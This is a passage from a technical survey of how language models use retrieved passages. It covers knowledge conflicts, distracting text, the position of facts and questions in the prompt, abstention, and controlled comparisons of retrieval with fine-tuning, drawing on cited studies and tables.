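A longer, coherent passage supporting the false statement made all 31 models more likely to follow it. Some of the smallest models couldn't name the author of any book in the test, so they had no learned answer that conflicted with the false one.

Facts that change over time are a particular problem because they most need retrieval. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that they were the most consistent sign that a model would resist its context, ahead of popularity. Jeripity Venkata found that how often people edit a subject's Wikidata entry had no effect, but most of the facts in that test, such as who directed a film, never change.

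### Adjusting the balance

Longpre and colleagues trained their models on altered passages, which almost eliminated answers from the weights and raised F1 by 4 to 7 points on questions from a different dataset. Another approach leaves the model alone and compares its probabilities with and without the passage:

score(Y) = (1 + a) × log P(Y | X, K) − a × log P(Y | X)

where a sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the model gives "Germany" a probability of 0.5 with the altered passage and 0.9 without it, and "Taiwan" 0.4 with it and 0.001 without. With a = 1 and natural logarithms, "Germany" scores −1.28 and "Taiwan" 5.08, so "Taiwan" wins. The rule is a close relative of the one that penalizes dull replies. It favours whatever the passage made more likely, whether or not the passage is true.

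Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, instead adjust the feed-forward layers, which hold many of a model's stored facts. The original weights stay fixed. For each token, a small added component multiplies a layer's output by

α = 2 / [1 + exp(−(w · h + b))]

Here h is the layer's input, and w and b are the only new weights. Both start at zero, so α starts at 1 and the model is unchanged at first. If training makes w · h + b equal to −1.1, α falls to 0.5 and the layer contributes half as much. If w · h + b is positive, the layer contributes more, which is useful when the passage is unreliable. SPARK trains w and b by reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that match the reference and have the right format.

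The table gives the average F1 on six question-answering datasets. CK-PLUG is an earlier method that adjusts the output probabilities.

| System | Qwen3, 1.7 billion weights | Qwen3, 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| No passages | 10.8 | 31.0 |
| Passages, unchanged model | 56.0 | 75.1 |
| Passages and CK-PLUG | 63.1 | 69.5 |
| Passages and ordinary fine-tuning | 65.5 | 75.2 |
| Passages and SPARK | 67.0 | 75.9 |

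The passages themselves made by far the largest difference. Even the small model used them well, so Pandey's 14.6% doesn't seem typical of small models. SPARK added 11 points for the small model but less than 1 for the larger one. Much of the small model's gain came from learning the expected answer format. On three of the datasets, it averaged 59.9 without training, 65.2 with only the format reward, and 69.1 with both rewards.

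On ConFiQA, which tests conflicts between passages and the knowledge in a model's weights, SPARK raised the larger model's exact-match score from 27.2 to 28.6 on simple questions and from 21.3 to 30.3 on questions that need several steps, though both scores are still low. SPARK did little damage elsewhere. It lowered the small model's score on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, by 1.2 points, while fine-tuning all the weights lowered it by 5.1.

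### Irrelevant and competing text

Other passages can also reduce the attention a relevant passage gets, because attention weights add up to one. Suppose the relevant fact has an attention score of 5 and there are 1,000 irrelevant tokens that each score −3. After the softmax, the fact gets about 75% of the attention. Adding two similar statements that also score 5 cuts its share to 30%.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested whether a model uses information in its prompt by hiding a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long prompt and asking for the code. A model with 1.5 billion weights answered correctly at least 96% of the time with up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text around the sentence. When statements of the same form, such as codes for other things, replaced the neutral text, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% on prompts of 8,000 tokens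 or more.

Most of the drop in accuracy came from statements that gave the river a different code. In prompts of up to about 2,000 tokens, five models averaged 97% to 100% without such a statement and 25% to 52% with at least one. If a text gives two codes and nothing shows which is correct, the context isn't sufficient to determine the answer, so this is mainly evidence about contradictions. The result with neutral text is more useful because it shows that length alone needn't stop a model from finding a fact.

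*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reached a different conclusion, partly from an experiment that hid the extra text from the model's attention but kept the gap it left. When Liu repeated this with the hidden code, the gap lowered the score by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while the same text left visible did not lower it. The gap itself seems to cause the harm. Length may still hurt on other tasks, since about 4,000 tokens of blank space lowered one model's MMLU score from 59.1% to 36.0%, although neutral text of the same length lowered it only to 57.5%.

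Real searches return passages that resemble the right one, so they are harder for a model to ignore than random text. *UNREAL* (2026) kept the right passage in the prompt and added others. Passages from a search did more harm than the same number of random ones, and the difference grew as more were added. In another test, a few selected passages worked better than the full text.

Putting a very large collection of documents in the prompt also dilutes the model's attention. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026), the right document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01 as the collection grew. Multiplying the attention scores by the logarithm of the collection's size reduced the problem, because it widens the gap between high and low scores.

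### A fact's position in the prompt

Language models used to miss facts in the middle of a long prompt. With GPT-3.5, moving the relevant document there could lower accuracy by more than 20 points. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 20 documents, placing the one with the answer at five different positions. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights. In Arabic, the gap for DeepSeek-V4 was 6.2 points.

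The other 19 documents were random, so the test is easier than reading real search results. Still, the weakness has clearly shrunk. Larger models generally had smaller gaps, and reasoning before answering narrowed them further, often because the model compared documents that disagreed. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) reports that training on long texts also made one model better at recovering facts from the middle.

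The position of the question is a bigger problem. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a school mathematics question either at the end of a prompt or in the middle, among other questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from four recent models, with 50 questions per condition.

| Model | Among solved problems, 64,000 tokens: end | Middle | Among unsolved problems, 8,000 tokens: end | Middle |
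|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 | 68 | 100 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 96 | 100 | 68 |
| GLM-5.1 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 64 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94 | 96 | 98 | 78 |

The accuracy of an older model, MiMo-v2-Flash, fell from 96% to 8% when the problem was placed among solved problems in a 64,000-token prompt. In the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to a surrounding problem, so the models had often solved the wrong problem rather than overlooked a fact. Repeating the question at the end of the 8,000-token prompts brought all nine models in the study to within 4 points of their usual accuracy. Putting the question after a long document pasted into a chatbot should therefore help.

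### Declining or asking for more

A system could decline whenever the automatic rater finds the context insufficient, but it would then lose the 35% to 62% of such questions that models get right. Joren and colleagues combine the rater's verdict with the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. In outline, the combined score is

score = 1 / [1 + exp(−(a + b × confidence + c × sufficient))]

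where "sufficient" is 1 or 0, and a, b and c are fitted to earlier answers. With invented values of −1, 3 and 1, an answer with a confidence of 0.6 scores 0.86 if the context is sufficient and 0.69 if it isn't. If the system answers only above 0.75, it gives the first answer and declines to give the second. A hospital could set a higher threshold than a quiz app.

In many cases, this raised the share of correct answers among those the models gave by 2 to 10 percentage points, but with Gemma on Musique, the rater's verdict added nothing to the model's own confidence.

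Training a model to decline to answer has worked less well. When Joren and colleagues replaced some of the answers in the training data with "I don't know", the models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined. One of them, Mistral 3, declined more but also got fewer questions right.

A system can also search again instead of giving up. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) lists several methods for doing this. FLARE searches when the model is uncertain about the text it just drafted. Self-RAG trains a model to produce special tokens that control when it searches, and Adaptive-RAG chooses a search strategy based on the question's complexity.

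Methods that rely on uncertainty miss the cases where a model is confidently wrong. In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, T5 was less confident with the altered passage than with the original in 74% of the questions from its training data, and in 69% of those from another dataset. Looking for a drop in confidence would therefore miss about a quarter to a third of the conflicts between a passage and the weights.

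## Which remedies help when compared under equal conditions

Gains from separate papers can't be ranked because the papers use different data, metrics and starting models. Topic words raised the share of informative chatbot replies by 12 percentage points, a knowledge graph raised BLEU by 1.8 points, and retrieval raised RETRO's accuracy on Natural Questions by 15 points. Even on a single task, the choice of baseline can matter as much as the remedy. On CommonGen, KG-BART's lead over BART is twice its lead over T5, so a lead of a point or two over another system is weak evidence for a remedy.

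Seemingly minor details, such as how the searched text was prepared, can matter even more. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) compared two June 2025 copies of Wikipedia as search sources for the same model. The model answered 59.1% of the SimpleQA questions correctly with a popular ready-made copy and 69.0% with a copy that kept more of the tables and info boxes.

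Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, found something similar for training on rewritten text. Using an earlier method's setup, they trained a model on 5 rewrites of each passage, and it correctly answered 58.2% of the questions about those passages. With 27 rewrites, it correctly answered 70.7%. They then used the same number of training tokens for every competing method they could run. Seven fixed prompts, used repeatedly, matched or beat systems that needed several stages or reinforcement learning.

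A fair comparison keeps the model, the text and the test the same, and changes only how the knowledge reaches the model. The clearest such comparisons are between retrieval and some form of training.

### The same text for training or for search

A developer with a fixed amount of text can train a model on all of it, or keep some of it back for the model to search. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*. They trained models with 30 million to 3 billion weights from scratch on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They then built searchable collections of up to 20 billion tokens from the same source. Each smaller collection was part of the larger ones, so that only the amount of text changed. For every question, a search program put the five best passages into the prompt.

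The nine benchmarks cover everyday reasoning (CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag and StrategyQA), science (SciQ, OpenBookQA and two sets from ARC) and general facts (Natural Questions and SimpleQA). The main score is the perplexity of the right answer, calculated per character. This formula describes the results:

L = A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β) + L₀ − C × N^(−δ) × (D / 10N)^(−ζ) × log(1 + ηR)

N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens and R the number of tokens in the searchable collection, all in billions. The first three terms describe a model without search. Its perplexity falls as the model grows (at a rate set by α) and as its training text grows (at a rate set by β), but never below L₀. A and B set the size of these two effects.

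The last term is the reduction that retrieval brings. C sets its overall size, and η sets how soon it appears as the collection grows. Smaller models gain more if δ is positive, and models with less training per weight gain more if ζ is positive. On Natural Questions, δ is 0.604, so a model a tenth of the size gains about four times as much (10^0.604) from the same collection. There, ζ is 0.258, so ten times as much training per weight cuts the gain to 55% of its previous size.

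Because of the logarithm, each further token in the collection adds less. With the fitted value of η, going from 1 billion to 20 billion tokens raises the gain by only about 22%. The measured gains levelled off even sooner. In the median case, one retrievable token per model weight already gave 91% of the largest gain. But on every benchmark, the fitted η was the highest value allowed, so the experiment can't show how small a collection would still be useful.

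To test the formula, Singh and colleagues predicted results for combinations of model size and training that they had left out of the fit. The average error was 6.3%, compared with 7.0% for a simpler formula in which retrieval helps every model equally and 9.2% for one with no retrieval term. So retrieval clearly helps. The evidence that its benefit depends on the model is more modest, although the full formula was more accurate than the simpler one on all nine benchmarks. When they left a whole model size out of the fit, the average error for that size was 11%, mostly because predictions for the smallest model were poor.

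The formula also gives an exchange rate between the two uses of text:

training tokens saved per retrievable token = (D′ − D) / R

D′ is the amount of training text that would give the same perplexity without search. If a model trained on 10 billion tokens matches one trained on 15 billion by searching a collection of 1 billion, each retrievable token replaces five training tokens. This replacement rate passed one at about five training tokens per weight and kept rising after that. The rate can be high even when search helps only a little, because late in training it takes a lot more text to get even a small improvement.

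This exchange rate is based on tokens and doesn't include the computation needed for indexing. The network that turned passages into vectors had 8 billion weights, so indexing the largest collection for the smallest model took almost 12 times as much computation as training that model. For the largest model, indexing took about a quarter as much computation as training.

### Perplexity and accuracy give opposite answers

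On seven of the nine benchmarks, perplexity fell more for smaller, less trained models. But when Singh and colleagues counted correct answers on six multiple-choice benchmarks, larger, longer-trained models improved more on all six. CommonsenseQA was the only one of the six where perplexity had also fallen more for these models.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose the passages raise a small model's probability for the right answer from 0.01 to 0.04, while its most likely wrong answer stays at 0.10. The right answer is now four times as likely, but the model still outputs the wrong one. In a larger model, the right answer rises from 0.20 to 0.26 while the most likely wrong answer stays at 0.22, so the model now outputs the right one. The larger model's probability for the right answer rose by a smaller factor, but only its improvement gives the user a correct answer.

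Singh and colleagues note that they used only one search program and one passage length, and always retrieved five passages, which probably understates what retrieval can do. They also note that perplexity doesn't capture everything that matters in use, and that the results may not hold for other model sizes, designs or text. To imitate a nearly perfect search, they put the right answer into the search query. Scores on SimpleQA and CommonsenseQA rose somewhat, but the overall trends stayed the same.

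The size limit seems the most serious. Even with passages, these models gave so few exact answers on Natural Questions and SimpleQA that Singh and colleagues could not fit the formula to accuracy on either. The passages were often on the right topic but didn't contain the answer. Sometimes a single date was enough to correct a response, as when a model was asked when anyone was last on the moon and its answer changed from "200 years ago" to 1972. On school mathematics problems, the search mostly returned worksheets, forum posts and product listings, and hardly helped.

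### Text the model has already seen

Retrieval helps models a lot even when it returns passages they have already trained on, which would not help an ideal learner. When Singh and colleagues let models with 728 million to 3 billion weights search their own training text, the perplexity gain was 72% to 92% as large as the gain from searching new text. The extra benefit of new text was largest for models with little training and generally approached zero as training went on. Much of the benefit of retrieval therefore comes from giving a model access to text that it trained on but did not learn to use.

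Fang and colleagues found the same in much larger models. They trained five models and then let each one search the datasets its training text came from. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how many times more training computation each model would need to reach the same MMLU score without search.

| Weights | MMLU without search | MMLU with search | Equivalent training computation |
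|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 billion | 48.7% | 60.6% | 5.3 times |
| 12.6 billion | 60.2% | 69.4% | 7.2 times |
| 23.3 billion | 66.2% | 74.1% | 4.7 times |
| 36.8 billion | 71.1% | 77.8% | 4.2 times |
| 77.8 billion | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.9 times |

The average is 4.86 times. The smaller models had trained on only part of the datasets, so some of the text was new to them. When the smallest model could search only the exact text it had trained on, it scored 58.6%. That is about 83% of its full gain, well within the range Singh and colleagues found with a different score.

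Leaked test questions don't explain the result either. Fang and colleagues found 14.1% of the MMLU questions somewhere in the datasets, but removing the documents that contained them hardly changed the gain. For Math-500, a set of mathematics problems, they found 32.0% of the questions. Leaks mattered more there, but a meaningful gain remained.

The benefit shrinks as models get larger, from 11.9 percentage points for the smallest model to 5.5 for the largest. In the multiple-choice results of Singh and colleagues, larger models gained more, but their largest model was less than half the size of the smallest one here. Models probably benefit more as they become able to use the passages, then less as they already store more of the information in them. The two studies used different benchmarks, so this explanation is tentative.

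Fang and colleagues also tried retrieval with an existing model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Retrieval raised its score from 1.5% to 74.0% on SimpleQA and from 71.6% to 77.7% on MMLU. Taking a majority vote over several answers, without retrieval, raised the MMLU score to 75.3%. The two methods together raised it to 81.0%, a gain of 9.4 points, which is almost the sum of their separate gains of 6.1 and 3.7 points, so extra computation when answering does not replace the retrieved passages.

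Retrieval helped with more than recalling facts. In the five models trained from scratch, it improved results as much as multiplying the training computation by 6.2 in science and mathematics subjects, and by 2.5 in the humanities. Fang and colleagues suggest that some of the science and mathematics material is harder to absorb in training, or that a longer prompt gives the model more room to work on the problem.

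### Why seen text can still help

Showing a model its training text again can help when the model has forgotten the text, and also when it has memorized the text perfectly but can't use it to answer a new question. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle". The model can answer "Who did Plato teach?" but usually not "Who taught Aristotle?" With the sentence in its prompt, it can answer both.

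In one experiment, small transformers were trained on invented facts about 1,000 things, such as "X contains Y". The training data included most facts in both directions but left out 200 of the reversed ones. The ordinary model recalled facts in the direction it had seen and could reverse a fact given in its prompt, but it scored close to zero on the 200 missing reversals. A model that also received relevant training documents answered them well.

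A second test used 4,096 codebooks, each of which replaces 40 symbols with others. The ordinary model could recite codebook pairs that it had never used to encode a message, but it could not encode one with them. Retrieval again solved the problem. Irrelevant documents brought no real improvement, so the benefit did not come from the longer prompt.

Lampinen and colleagues made sure that a relevant document was always among those retrieved, so these experiments show what retrieval can do when the search succeeds. The models also had to learn how to use such documents. When no training document stated a fact in both directions, the model with retrieval got only about 12% of the missing reversals right. In a maze task, where the model had to find objects it had passed but never looked for, retrieval helped, but performance was still far from perfect.

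Developers could instead add the reversed facts to the training text, much as EntiGraph writes out relations between entities. But they would have to guess which questions people will ask, whereas a stored document can help with questions nobody expected.

### How much text to search

Even if one token per weight gives most of the benefit, a much larger collection can still help. In *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, Shao, He and colleagues (2024) built a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens from web pages, books, scientific papers, code and other sources, and perplexity kept falling as they used more of it. The table shows the scores of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. MedQA consists of questions from medical exams.

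| Test | No search | Wikipedia only | Full collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.1 | 72.6 | 77.0 |
| Natural Questions | 26.6 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| MMLU | 45.8 | 48.3 | 49.3 |
| MedQA | 36.6 | 38.5 | 39.4 |

The full collection is about 45 times the size of all its encyclopedia text, but TriviaQA was the only benchmark where it clearly improved on Wikipedia. Natural Questions takes its answers from Wikipedia, so more text had little to add. The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to. Shao and colleagues plotted collection size on a logarithmic scale, so steady progress on their plot means that each further gain needs several times more text. Their collection also held about 200 tokens per model weight, ten times the highest ratio in the study by Singh and colleagues. A rare fact may appear only in a very large collection.

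With fewer than 100 billion tokens to search, the 7-billion-weight model beat the 13-billion-weight version without search on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, but not on MMLU or MedQA, which require more reasoning. Pythia, an older family of models, gained a lot on the factual questions but stayed near chance on MMLU and MedQA even with 12 billion weights, while the better-trained OLMo models gained on all four. This supports the idea that a model has to be capable enough before retrieved passages help it with harder questions.

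The perplexity results warrant some caution because much, though not all, of the improvement disappeared when Shao and colleagues removed every document that shared eight consecutive words with the test text. The same filter hardly affected accuracy on Natural Questions.

### New facts: training or retrieval

Events after the training cutoff make a cleaner test, because the model can't have stored them. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) tested three models on 910 multiple-choice questions, written with GPT-4's help, about events in the United States from August to November 2023. The models received the relevant Wikipedia articles either as further training text or through search. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with over 10,000 questions about events of 2024,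 each requiring several facts to be combined. Both studies included the version of Mistral with 7 billion weights, whose accuracy is shown below. Guessing would give 25%.

| Added knowledge | Events of 2023 | Events of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1% | 27.6% |
| Training on the articles | 50.4% | 32.0% |
| Training on the articles and ten paraphrases | 58.8% | – |
| Training on questions and answers | – | 81.3% |
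| Retrieval | 87.5% | 65.4% |
| Retrieval and training on paraphrases | 83.0% | – |

Retrieval was far better than training on the articles in both studies. Training made one model worse in the older study, lowering Llama 2's score from 35.3% to 21.9%. Combining training with retrieval was worse than retrieval alone for all three models. However, each question came from a single passage in the searchable collection, which made the search unusually easy.

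Both studies may also have tested weak forms of training. The older study used only ten paraphrases, though accuracy rose with each one added, while Tang and colleagues used thousands of rewrites. In the newer study, Yang and colleagues trained only a small adapter in the attention layers, and Kaplan and colleagues found that attention layers alone hardly learn new facts. Tang and colleagues also cite models with about 8 billion weights that, after training with a rewriting method called Active Reading, did better on Wikipedia-based SimpleQA questions than models given the full text in their prompt.

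The 81.3% for training on questions is not clearly another win for training, because the comparison with retrieval isn't equal. The practice questions came from the same passages as the test questions, so the model had probably seen some of the tested facts before. The model also had an added classifier that learned to pick the right option, and this classifier may have learned how right options tend to differ from wrong ones. The retrieval system had only three examples in its prompt.

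### Rare and well-known subjects

Rare facts are a different case, because a model may have seen them in training without storing them. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2024), in *Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge*, compared fine-tuning and retrieval on twelve models with 80 million to 11 billion weights, using questions such as "In what city was Lisa Miller born?" The models were fine-tuned on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the opening summaries of Wikipedia articles. The "ideal" search always returned the summary of the right article, while the real one used DPR, the vector search from the original RAG system. The table gives accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure subjects.

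| Model | Neither | Training | Real search | Ideal search | Ideal search and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM 2, 1.6 billion weights | 17.0% | 21.8% | 55.7% | 76.1% | 82.1% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 21.5% | 30.7% | 60.1% | 80.3% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 32.5% | 32.8% | 61.5% | 81.3% | 81.5% |

Even the real search helped far more than training, although DPR ranked the right summary first for only 59.4% of the questions. Given a passage, the smallest of these models scored nearly as high as one five times its size. Adding training to retrieval helped most of the small models, but on PopQA it mostly lowered the scores of models with 7 billion weights or more, perhaps because it made them worse at reasoning from a passage.

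Retrieval helped most with the least-known subjects. The search was also more accurate for them, probably because fewer misleading documents mention an obscure person. Soudani and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Mallen and colleagues that retrieval can lower accuracy on well-known subjects, where the model may already have the answer and a poor passage can mislead it. Mallen and colleagues therefore built a system that searches only when a search is likely to help.

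Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of questions about famous people and 20% about obscure people without search, and 80% and 60% with search. If half the questions are about each group, it gets 55% right by never searching, 70% by always searching, and 75% by searching only for obscure people. To search selectively, the system needs some way to tell the two groups apart, such as the number of views each person's Wikipedia page gets.

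### The remedies side by side

The table lists the remedies, but scores in different rows can't be compared. The evidence is also uneven, since some rows rely on small models from before large-scale pretraining.

| Remedy | Gap it closes | Controlled evidence | Does it still help stronger models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical tags and parses | Structure that the model extracts badly | Automatic parses did not help BERT label English sentences, but a parse nearly doubled BLEU for Chintang | Only in languages with little training text |
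| Keywords and topic words | Many valid outputs | With topic words, 44.7% of replies were relevant and informative, up from 32.3% | Unclear, though a user's own keywords can still show what the user wants |
| Small memories with copying | Facts and names missing from the input or vocabulary | Copying raised ROUGE-1 for news summaries from 31.3 to 36.4 | The need remains, but current models can read facts from the prompt |
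| Memories trained with the model | Facts and common phrases that the weights handle poorly | Engram beat a model of equal size and computation by 3.4 points on MMLU | Yes, at 27 billion weights |
| Knowledge graphs in the network | Missing links between concepts | Random facts worked as well as matching ones in several BERT-based systems | Doubtful, although graphs can help a search program find passages |
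| More pretraining and larger models | Common facts, grammar and some rare facts | T5's closed-book score on Natural Questions rose from 25.9 to 32.6 as it grew | Yes, but recent and private facts stay out of reach |
| Extra training tasks | Skills that the main loss barely rewards | An extra loss raised a chatbot's choice of the right sentence from 13.4% to 21.1% | As instruction tuning, yes; for single tasks, unclear |
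| Training on new documents | Recent or specialized facts | Mistral rose from 48.1% to 58.8% in the test by Ovadia and colleagues | Yes, at 14 billion weights, but it can damage older facts |
| Retrieval | Recent, rare, forgotten or hard-to-use facts | Searching the training datasets added 5.5 to 11.9 points on MMLU in the test by Fang and colleagues | Yes, but the gain shrinks on material that the model already knows |
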